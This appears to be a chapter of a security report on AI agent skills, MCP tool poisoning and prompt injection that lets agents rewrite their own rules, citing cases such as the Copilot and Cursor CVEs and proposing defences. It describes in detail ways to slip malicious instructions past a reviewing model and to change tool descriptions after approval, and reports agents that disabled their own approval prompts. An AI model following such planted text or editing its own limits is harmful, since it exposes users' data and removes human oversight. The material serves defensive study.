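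Ox Security, another vendor, published a larger survey in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company analysed 542,207 components from four ecosystems, including agent skills. Of the skills it flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's description), 44% told agents to send data out, and none executed code on installation. These are the company's own counts, and they do not show what share of all skills is dangerous. They suggest that scanners built to find code that runs on installation are poorly suited to checking skills.

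Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, asked how easily an attacker could get a malicious skill listed, found and chosen by editing only its text. They began with 100 real skills from ClawHub, 20 each for email, travel, tax, health and prompts.

Registries commonly use an embedding model to turn each skill's text into a vector, then rank skills by how close their vectors are to that of the search query. Saha and colleagues added about 20 tokens to a skill to bring its vector closer to the query's. With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill outscored its original 86% of the time. It reached the top ten in 80% of cases, but it competed with only the 20 leading skills in its category, so random placement would put it there about 50% of the time. The top three is a better measure, and altered skills reached it in 56% of cases, against about 15% by chance.

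A registry can make this harder by counting downloads. In a score modelled on ClawHub's,

$$S=S_{\text{lex}}+S_{\text{vec}}+0.08\log(1+d),$$

the first term measures shared words, the second the closeness of the vectors, and $d$ is the number of downloads. Altered skills with an average download count still beat the baseline in 74% of cases. When a skill started with no downloads among other new arrivals, it won 94% of the time at launch and 40% an hour later, once the others had gathered some downloads. But downloads are a weak protection if an attacker can buy or fake them.

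The next test gave each agent a choice between two skills with the same function. One skill's description had an extra sentence that exaggerated its abilities, urged its use, or claimed that it was secure or well maintained. Averaged over four models and 2,000 trials per model, agents chose the skill with the added sentence 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. All the added sentences were promotional, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the claims from a possible preference for longer descriptions, though an attacker could exploit either.

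For vetting, the researchers built a local copy of a ClawHub-style review, with fixed rules, a reviewing language model and a malware scan. They inserted 94 malicious instructions into skills that had passed it. The review marks a skill as clean, suspicious or malicious, and blocks only the last group. The shares that it did not block were:

| How the malicious instruction appears | Not blocked |
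|---|---|
| Stated directly | about 32% |
| With an appeal to the reviewing model to approve it | 36.5% |
| As part of a completion checklist | 66.3% |
| Reworded as routine work | 73.9% |
| Beyond the part of the file that the reviewing model reads | 100% |

The review marked every directly stated instruction as at least suspicious, so holding back suspicious skills would have stopped them all, though honest authors would have faced more delays. Reading the whole file in sections would fix the failure in the last row. Rewording has no such simple fix, because it exploits the model's judgement. The results come from a copy of the pipeline, and ClawHub's own pipeline may differ or have changed since.

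### A link whose contents changed after review

In 2026, the security company AIR published, as an experiment, a skill that even a perfect review would have passed. The skill, `brand-landingpage`, was presented as a way to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR submitted it to a collection with about 36,000 stars on GitHub, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised it on Instagram. All the scanners AIR tried rated it safe.

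The skill instructed the agent to consult the tool's documentation at a linked address and install whatever was missing. The link first led to the real documentation. AIR, which owned the linked domain, later replaced that page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only reported the user's email address to AIR. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the submission and its review on GitHub and found the skill file still online three months after AIR's report. Hoppe's findings confirm the method, but AIR is the only source for the claim that the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News points out that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace.

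The case also exposes a gap in ranking text by role. The linked page, whose author can rewrite it at any time, reaches the agent as a tool result, which a well-trained model should treat with suspicion. But the skill has more authority, and it includes an instruction to regard the page as "the ground truth". Under Wallace and colleagues' definition, an instruction on the page would then be aligned with a higher-ranked one, so the agent should follow it.

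### Pinned versions and controlled loading

Pinning means approving one exact version of a skill. The organisation stores a hash of the reviewed folder, and the loader refuses any folder whose hash differs. Palo Alto Networks' *Trust and Remove Trusted Skills* describes a scanner that ties approval to a bundle's exact fingerprint in this way. Pinning guarantees that the agent loads the files somebody reviewed, and a signature adds proof of who published them. Neither would have stopped AIR's skill, whose files never changed. To prevent that, the organisation could copy the linked documentation into the pinned folder and block the skill from fetching anything else. *Skills Are Not Islands* recommends manifests that record the source and version of every skill, package and service a skill depends on, which would at least show the reviewer what lies outside the folder.

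Besides enforcing a hash, the loader can refuse to run commands, which removes the load-time attack completely. It can also discard header fields. Evans suggests a list of forbidden fields, but a list of permitted ones is safer because it also blocks fields that a vendor adds later. A loader that applies deterministic composition to settings, keeping only the name, description and body, leaves the skill's author no way to approve tools, hide the skill or pick the model.

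Developers can also take the choice of skill away from the model. According to the Japanese company Classmethod, the field `disable-model-invocation` stops Claude from loading a skill by itself, so the user has to call it by name. Persuasive descriptions like those Saha and colleagues tested then can't influence which skill Claude loads. In the email assistant, the developer could load the expenses skill only when the user presses a button marked "File expenses", and write the skill's description in the system prompt themselves. This is less convenient for the user, and a malicious skill can still do harm once the user presses the button. Whoever controls the installation must also set the field, since an attacker will leave it out.

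Limits on permissions are the only one of these remedies that still helps when the reviewed skill itself is bad. Schmotz and colleagues recommend giving each skill the smallest set of abilities that it needs. The `allowed-tools` field does the reverse. If $P$ is the set of tools that the user has already approved and $R$ the set listed in the skill's header, the agent may use $P\cup R$ without asking, and the skill's author chooses $R$. Suppose instead that the organisation writes a grant $G$ for each skill and that the agent has the tools $T$. While following the skill, it may then use only

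$$T\cap G.$$

Nothing the author writes in the skill can enlarge this set. For expenses, $G$ could contain reading mail and filling in a claim, but not sending mail or opening web pages. An instruction to copy receipts to a stranger would then fail even if the model tried to follow it.

The restriction has to last as long as the skill's text remains in the assistant's context. In Claude Code the body of a skill stays in the conversation, so a malicious sentence in it could take effect later, when the user asks for an ordinary reply to a customer and the assistant is allowed to send mail again. The application can keep the restriction for the rest of the session, or run the skill in a separate agent with its own conversation, which Anthropic lists as a Claude Code feature. The separate agent's answer could still carry an instruction back, but an expense claim needs only an amount, a date and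 a supplier from a known list, all of which the restricted types of Jacob and colleagues can represent.

A skill for sending invoices is harder to confine because its job is to send mail outside the company. Its permissions have to allow this, so the remaining protection is a rule about which documents may go to which customers. The organisation has to write that rule itself because the skill's author can't be trusted to supply it.

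## Case reports of agents whose rules were changed by untrusted input

A rule about which documents an email assistant may send outside the company works only while outsiders cannot change the rule. In several documented cases, the agent could edit its own rules, so an attacker who could get the agent to follow instructions could also change what it was allowed to do.

### A claimed rule and a stored one

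An email can contain a false claim about the rules, such as that the company no longer requires approval for outside mail. A model may treat the claim as true even though the email is tool text and the real rule is still in the system message. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* reports tests of Copilot, the company's coding assistant, in the editor VS Code. The editor sent system text, user requests and tool output as separate messages, but models still tended to treat a tool result that imitated Copilot's system prompt as part of the real one. The effect of such a claim normally ends with the conversation, because the next session starts from the stored rules.

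Now suppose the stranger writes on Monday that the rule about asking before sending mail outside the company is out of date and causes errors, and the assistant deletes the rule from its settings file. The user receives an ordinary summary of the morning's mail. On Tuesday the application copies the file into the system message, as its developer intended, but without the rule. When someone emails to ask for the payroll figures, the model has no rule about outside mail to weigh against the request.

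Let $P_k$ be the stored policy at the start of session $k$, and $u_k$ the untrusted text that the assistant reads during that session. Fixed composition guarantees that $u_k$ cannot change the system message within session $k$. If the assistant can write to the file, however, the next session starts from

$$P_{k+1}=F(P_k,u_k),$$

where $F$ stands for whatever the assistant does to the file. Tuesday's system message can therefore depend on Monday's mail, although the guarantee held on both days.

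Inspecting Tuesday's prompt would not help much, because the settings text comes from the expected file and has the expected role, and a deleted rule leaves no suspicious phrase for a filter to find. The damage is greater if the file holds a permission that the application enforces in code, because Monday's edit then removes a control that would have worked even if the model were completely deceived.

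### Copilot's approval setting

The 2025 Copilot flaw (CVE-2025-53773) involved a permission of this kind. Copilot could edit files in the open project without asking, and the project's settings file could contain an experimental option that approved every tool call automatically. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how an instruction planted in a source file, web page or tool result told Copilot to turn the option on. Copilot immediately stopped asking for confirmation and ran a command on the developer's computer, without needing a second session.

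Rehberger's demonstration opened the calculator. He also showed that an attacker could download malware and control the machine remotely. He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, replied that it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix in August. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 7.8 out of 10. It lists versions of Visual Studio 2022 before 17.14.12 as affected, although Rehberger worked in VS Code, a different editor.

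GitHub traces the underlying problem to the editor saving each change before showing the user buttons to keep or undo it, so pressing "keep" did nothing. Other parts of the editor reloaded their settings as soon as the file changed. In one of GitHub's own tests, text in a bug report made Copilot alter the command that starts an outside tool, and the calculator opened before the tester could respond. GitHub then stopped the agent from editing files outside the project and began requiring confirmation for edits to sensitive files, such as settings.

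### Cursor's list of tool servers

Another code editor, Cursor, had a similar flaw in its tool configuration. Cursor connects to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which programs called MCP servers offer tools to agents. A configuration file lists the command that starts each server, so anyone who can add an entry can make Cursor run a command.

*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes an attack that began with a message in a public Slack channel. Cursor read the message through a legitimate Slack server, which led it to suggest an "improvement" to its configuration file. Cursor saved the suggested edit immediately and started the new entry, even if the user rejected the suggestion. Abu's test command only created an empty file, but a real attacker could have run any program with the developer's privileges. His team at Aim Labs reported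 the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a fix the next day.

MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-54135, describes a narrower gap. Cursor asked before editing an existing hidden settings file but not before creating a new one, so projects without an MCP configuration file were vulnerable. Abu names version 1.3 as the fix, while the record lists 1.3.9. Developers of similar products should test for the fault as both sources describe it, since a check on edits can miss new files and a check that runs after saving comes too late.

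Protection for sensitive files also depends on the code that recognises them. Microsoft's *CVE-2025-62453* (November 2025) describes a way to bypass VS Code's new protection. An attacker with access to a repository could plant a malicious file there and wait for the user to ask Copilot to review it. Microsoft's *CVE-2025-62449* attributes a similar bypass in the Copilot Chat extension to path traversal, in which the way a file path is written hides which folder it leads to. OSV's *CVE-2026-45482* (2026) records another path traversal flaw in Copilot and VS Code but does not specify which security feature it bypasses.

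### Altered settings and planted text in 2026

Some attackers have changed agents' settings without deceiving a model. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) analyses malicious packages whose names resemble those of popular ones, such as Claude Code. The packages steal credentials, install a hostile MCP server and register it in coding assistants such as Cursor. In August, a worm called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 440 packages, according to OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026). Five days later, five GitHub repositories were still distributing infected settings files for Claude Code and VS Code.

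These were real attacks, but they are evidence about ordinary malware, not prompt injection. They still matter for agent design because a confirmation step inside the agent's editing tool does not stop another program from writing to the same file, which the agent will load as trusted text in its next session.

In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, a compromised coding agent left malicious text in a development file, and the text later influenced a newly started agent. Evans demonstrated a similar route into later sessions in a HiddenLayer test, where a skill wrote to a project's stored memory without a permission request.

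Where the planted text ends up makes a large difference. Fu and colleagues gave agents the same malicious text, byte for byte, in three places. The attack success rates were:

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Static debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log from a running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Diagnostic message returned after the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

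An attacker who plants text in an ordinary file may therefore achieve little. None of the three places was an instruction file, which an application loads as a set of rules, so the table does not show how well the same text would work in one.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

An MCP server supplies a description of each tool, which the agent's application adds to the prompt to explain when and how to use the tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated in Cursor that a description can also change how the agent uses other tools. The researchers connected a trusted server that could send email and a hostile server whose only tool added numbers. The adding tool's description included an instruction to send all email to the attacker's address. Cursor then sent every email there, even when the user had named a different recipient.

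A careful user might spot such a sentence before approving the tool. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days later, showed how an attacker could add one after approval. The server at first offered a harmless tool that gave a fact of the day. From its second launch, it supplied a new tool description that told the agent to redirect WhatsApp messages and include the user's chat history. The clients that Invariant Labs examined did not notify users of changed descriptions. The agent never had to call the hostile tool, because its description was already in the prompt. Cursor asked for approval to send the message, but its dialog showed a harmless greeting, with the chat history out of sight to the right.

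Invariant Labs then tried the attack without a hostile server, by putting the same kind of false rule in a WhatsApp message. The original wording failed, and the agent leaked the user's contacts only after the researchers imitated the end of a message record. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. The evidence is weak because they give no counts, but it fits the instruction hierarchy. If they are right, a changed tool description would be more dangerous than a hostile email with the same text.

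The protocol's developers have since changed the standard several times, and the June 2025 revision added a page of security advice (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The protocol also lets a server notify clients that its tools have changed. A client should then fetch the list again, though several popular client libraries reuse an old copy by default (tianpan.co, *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool*, 2026). Fetching the list again keeps it current but does not by itself protect the user, since the client can put an altered description straight into the prompt.

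The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, and tool lists are no longer supposed to vary between connections (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A reviewer and a user who connect at the same time should therefore receive the same tool descriptions, but a malicious server can break this rule and send them different ones.

Two weeks after that revision, an attacker used a server that gave different clients different tool descriptions. Fogel (2026) reports in *Deadbugz* that the server offered tools for formatting and summarising text and counted each client's calls. After three calls from a client, it changed that client's tool descriptions into instructions to look for passwords and keys and to hide this from the user. A quick security test would have ended before the switch. Fogel triggered the switch with harmless requests and found the same logic in the server's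 public source code.

The attacker tried to spread the hostile server through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. One GitHub account submitted 23 of them to unrelated projects within 74 minutes on 10 August, and 17 added the server to a project's tool configuration. When Fogel reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were still open and none had been merged. Fogel reports no victim. Each project's maintainers had to accept the change before the server could be added to the configuration.

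Fogel recommends that clients store a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves it. If the definition changes, the client should show the change and require new approval before the tool can influence sensitive actions. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* describes a scanner for such changes.

A tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) describes postmark-mcp, a real package that secretly added an extra recipient to every email agents sent through it. According to Fogel, an update introduced this behaviour after the package had gained users. The attack was in the program's code, so a fingerprint of the description alone could have missed it. Pinning the whole package would have caught the update. However, the client cannot inspect the code of a tool that runs on someone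 else's server.

### Why these cases give no rate

A case report can show that an attack worked on a particular version of a product, and others can repeat the steps to test a fix. Estimating how often such attacks succeed requires a count of attempts, and estimating how often they happen requires a count of the agents that attackers targeted. Rehberger notes that invisible instructions made his attack much less reliable, but he gives no numbers. Researchers tend to publish their successes, and several of these reports come from companies that sell protection for agents.

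At least three outside researchers found versions of the Copilot flaw, according to Embrace The Red. This suggests that the flaw was fairly easy to find, but it is weak evidence about criminal use. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, marked exploitation as "none" for Copilot one day after the record appeared and for Cursor on the day its record was published, so neither assessment could cover later attacks. In June 2026, the Copilot record on GCVE carried a score of 0.1209 from a system that forecasts exploitation, or about a 12% chance over the next 30 days.

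As of April 2026, PolicyLayer had found no publicly named victim of a changed tool description in production. There could be victims who don't know they were attacked. In Invariant Labs' email demonstration, the altered recipient appeared only in the details of the tool call, not in the rest of the visible conversation.

### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

An assistant that learns from mail must be able to store something that depends on mail. The developer can separate its stored policy into rules $A$, which grant or limit authority, and notes $M$, which record what it has learned. The rules should then change only according to

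$$A_{k+1}=G(A_k,v_k),$$

where $v_k$ contains only what an authorised person enters through a channel the agent cannot use. The mail can still affect $M$, but the application loads the notes as data and never as rules.

The most dependable way to stop an agent from changing its own rules is to store them where the agent's process cannot write. The operating system then blocks the change, whichever tool or command the agent tries. An approval step inside an editing tool covers less. VS Code's guide *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that its approval step for sensitive files does not guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools, and that automatic approval modes can bypass it. It also states that instructions to the model "aren't an enforcement boundary", so telling the agent to leave its settings alone does not replace write restrictions.

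Developers who rely on approval need to cover every way of changing a file. Feldman's *Harden tool authorization* describes a change to the Zed editor that requires confirmation whenever the agent edits, copies, moves or deletes anything in a settings folder, even if the user has allowed all other actions. Broad protection can interrupt ordinary work, though. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes defaults that require confirmation before edits to editor settings and to project files that list a program's dependencies, which a coding agent often has good reason to change. Users can loosen the defaults by adding patterns, but the last matching pattern takes precedence, so one careless addition can remove the protection.

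A separate settings screen lets the agent propose a rule without adopting it. The application shows the complete old and new text, waits for the signed-in user to confirm, and only then saves exactly the text it displayed. A "yes" in the chat is weaker evidence of approval, because the model may mistake a forged message for the user's. The user has to review each change. These reviews should be much rarer than approvals of individual actions, but a user who accepts every proposal will also accept those prompted by untrusted input.

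A company administrator can lock some rules so that neither the user nor the agent can change them, but the lock works only if the software running the agent enforces it. According to VS Code, the Claude and Codex agents cannot enforce the controls that an organisation sets for Copilot, so VS Code disables those agents when such controls are in place, unless an administrator makes an exception.

Labels that persist in storage would let the assistant write notes freely while limiting what those notes can do later. The application would save each note's source and mark the note as untrusted if the assistant had read untrusted text before writing it. This would extend the information-flow labels of FIDES across sessions. The labels must stay attached when notes are summarised or copied, or a stranger's request could later be mistaken for the assistant's own opinion. Fu and colleagues likewise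 suggest tying feedback to its source and to what that source may authorise, but they leave the design to future work.

The drawback is that an email assistant reads strangers' mail before almost everything it does, so almost every note it writes will be labelled untrusted. Suppose the user asks about the day's mail and then says, "Always send my reports as PDFs." The session already includes a stranger's email, so the assistant's note of this preference gets the untrusted label and cannot become a rule. The application could avoid this by copying the user's message directly into the proposal, instead of asking the model to restate it, and sending the proposal to the settings screen.

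A version check at load compares the rules file's hash with the one saved when the file was last approved. It would catch Monday's deletion, as long as the assistant's settings tool cannot also update the saved hash. It would also catch malware that changed the file but not the saved hash. An agent that legitimately revises its rules every day would fail the check each day until someone approved the new version, so the check suits permissions and instruction files better than memory.

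For the email assistant, these remedies could divide the stored text as follows:

| Stored text | Who can change it | What the assistant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to send outside mail | user, on the settings screen | changing its own limits |
| Length and tone of summaries | assistant, from preset choices | preferences the developer did not foresee |
| Notes learned from mail | assistant, with source labels | turning a note into a rule |
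| Tool descriptions and code | developer, after review | automatic updates |

The notes remain a risk even when the application loads them as tool text. The false address for the accountant that can mislead a CaMeL plan could also be saved in a note and used in a later session. No rule would change and every hash would still match, so the function that sends mail should check the recipient against a list that the assistant cannot edit.
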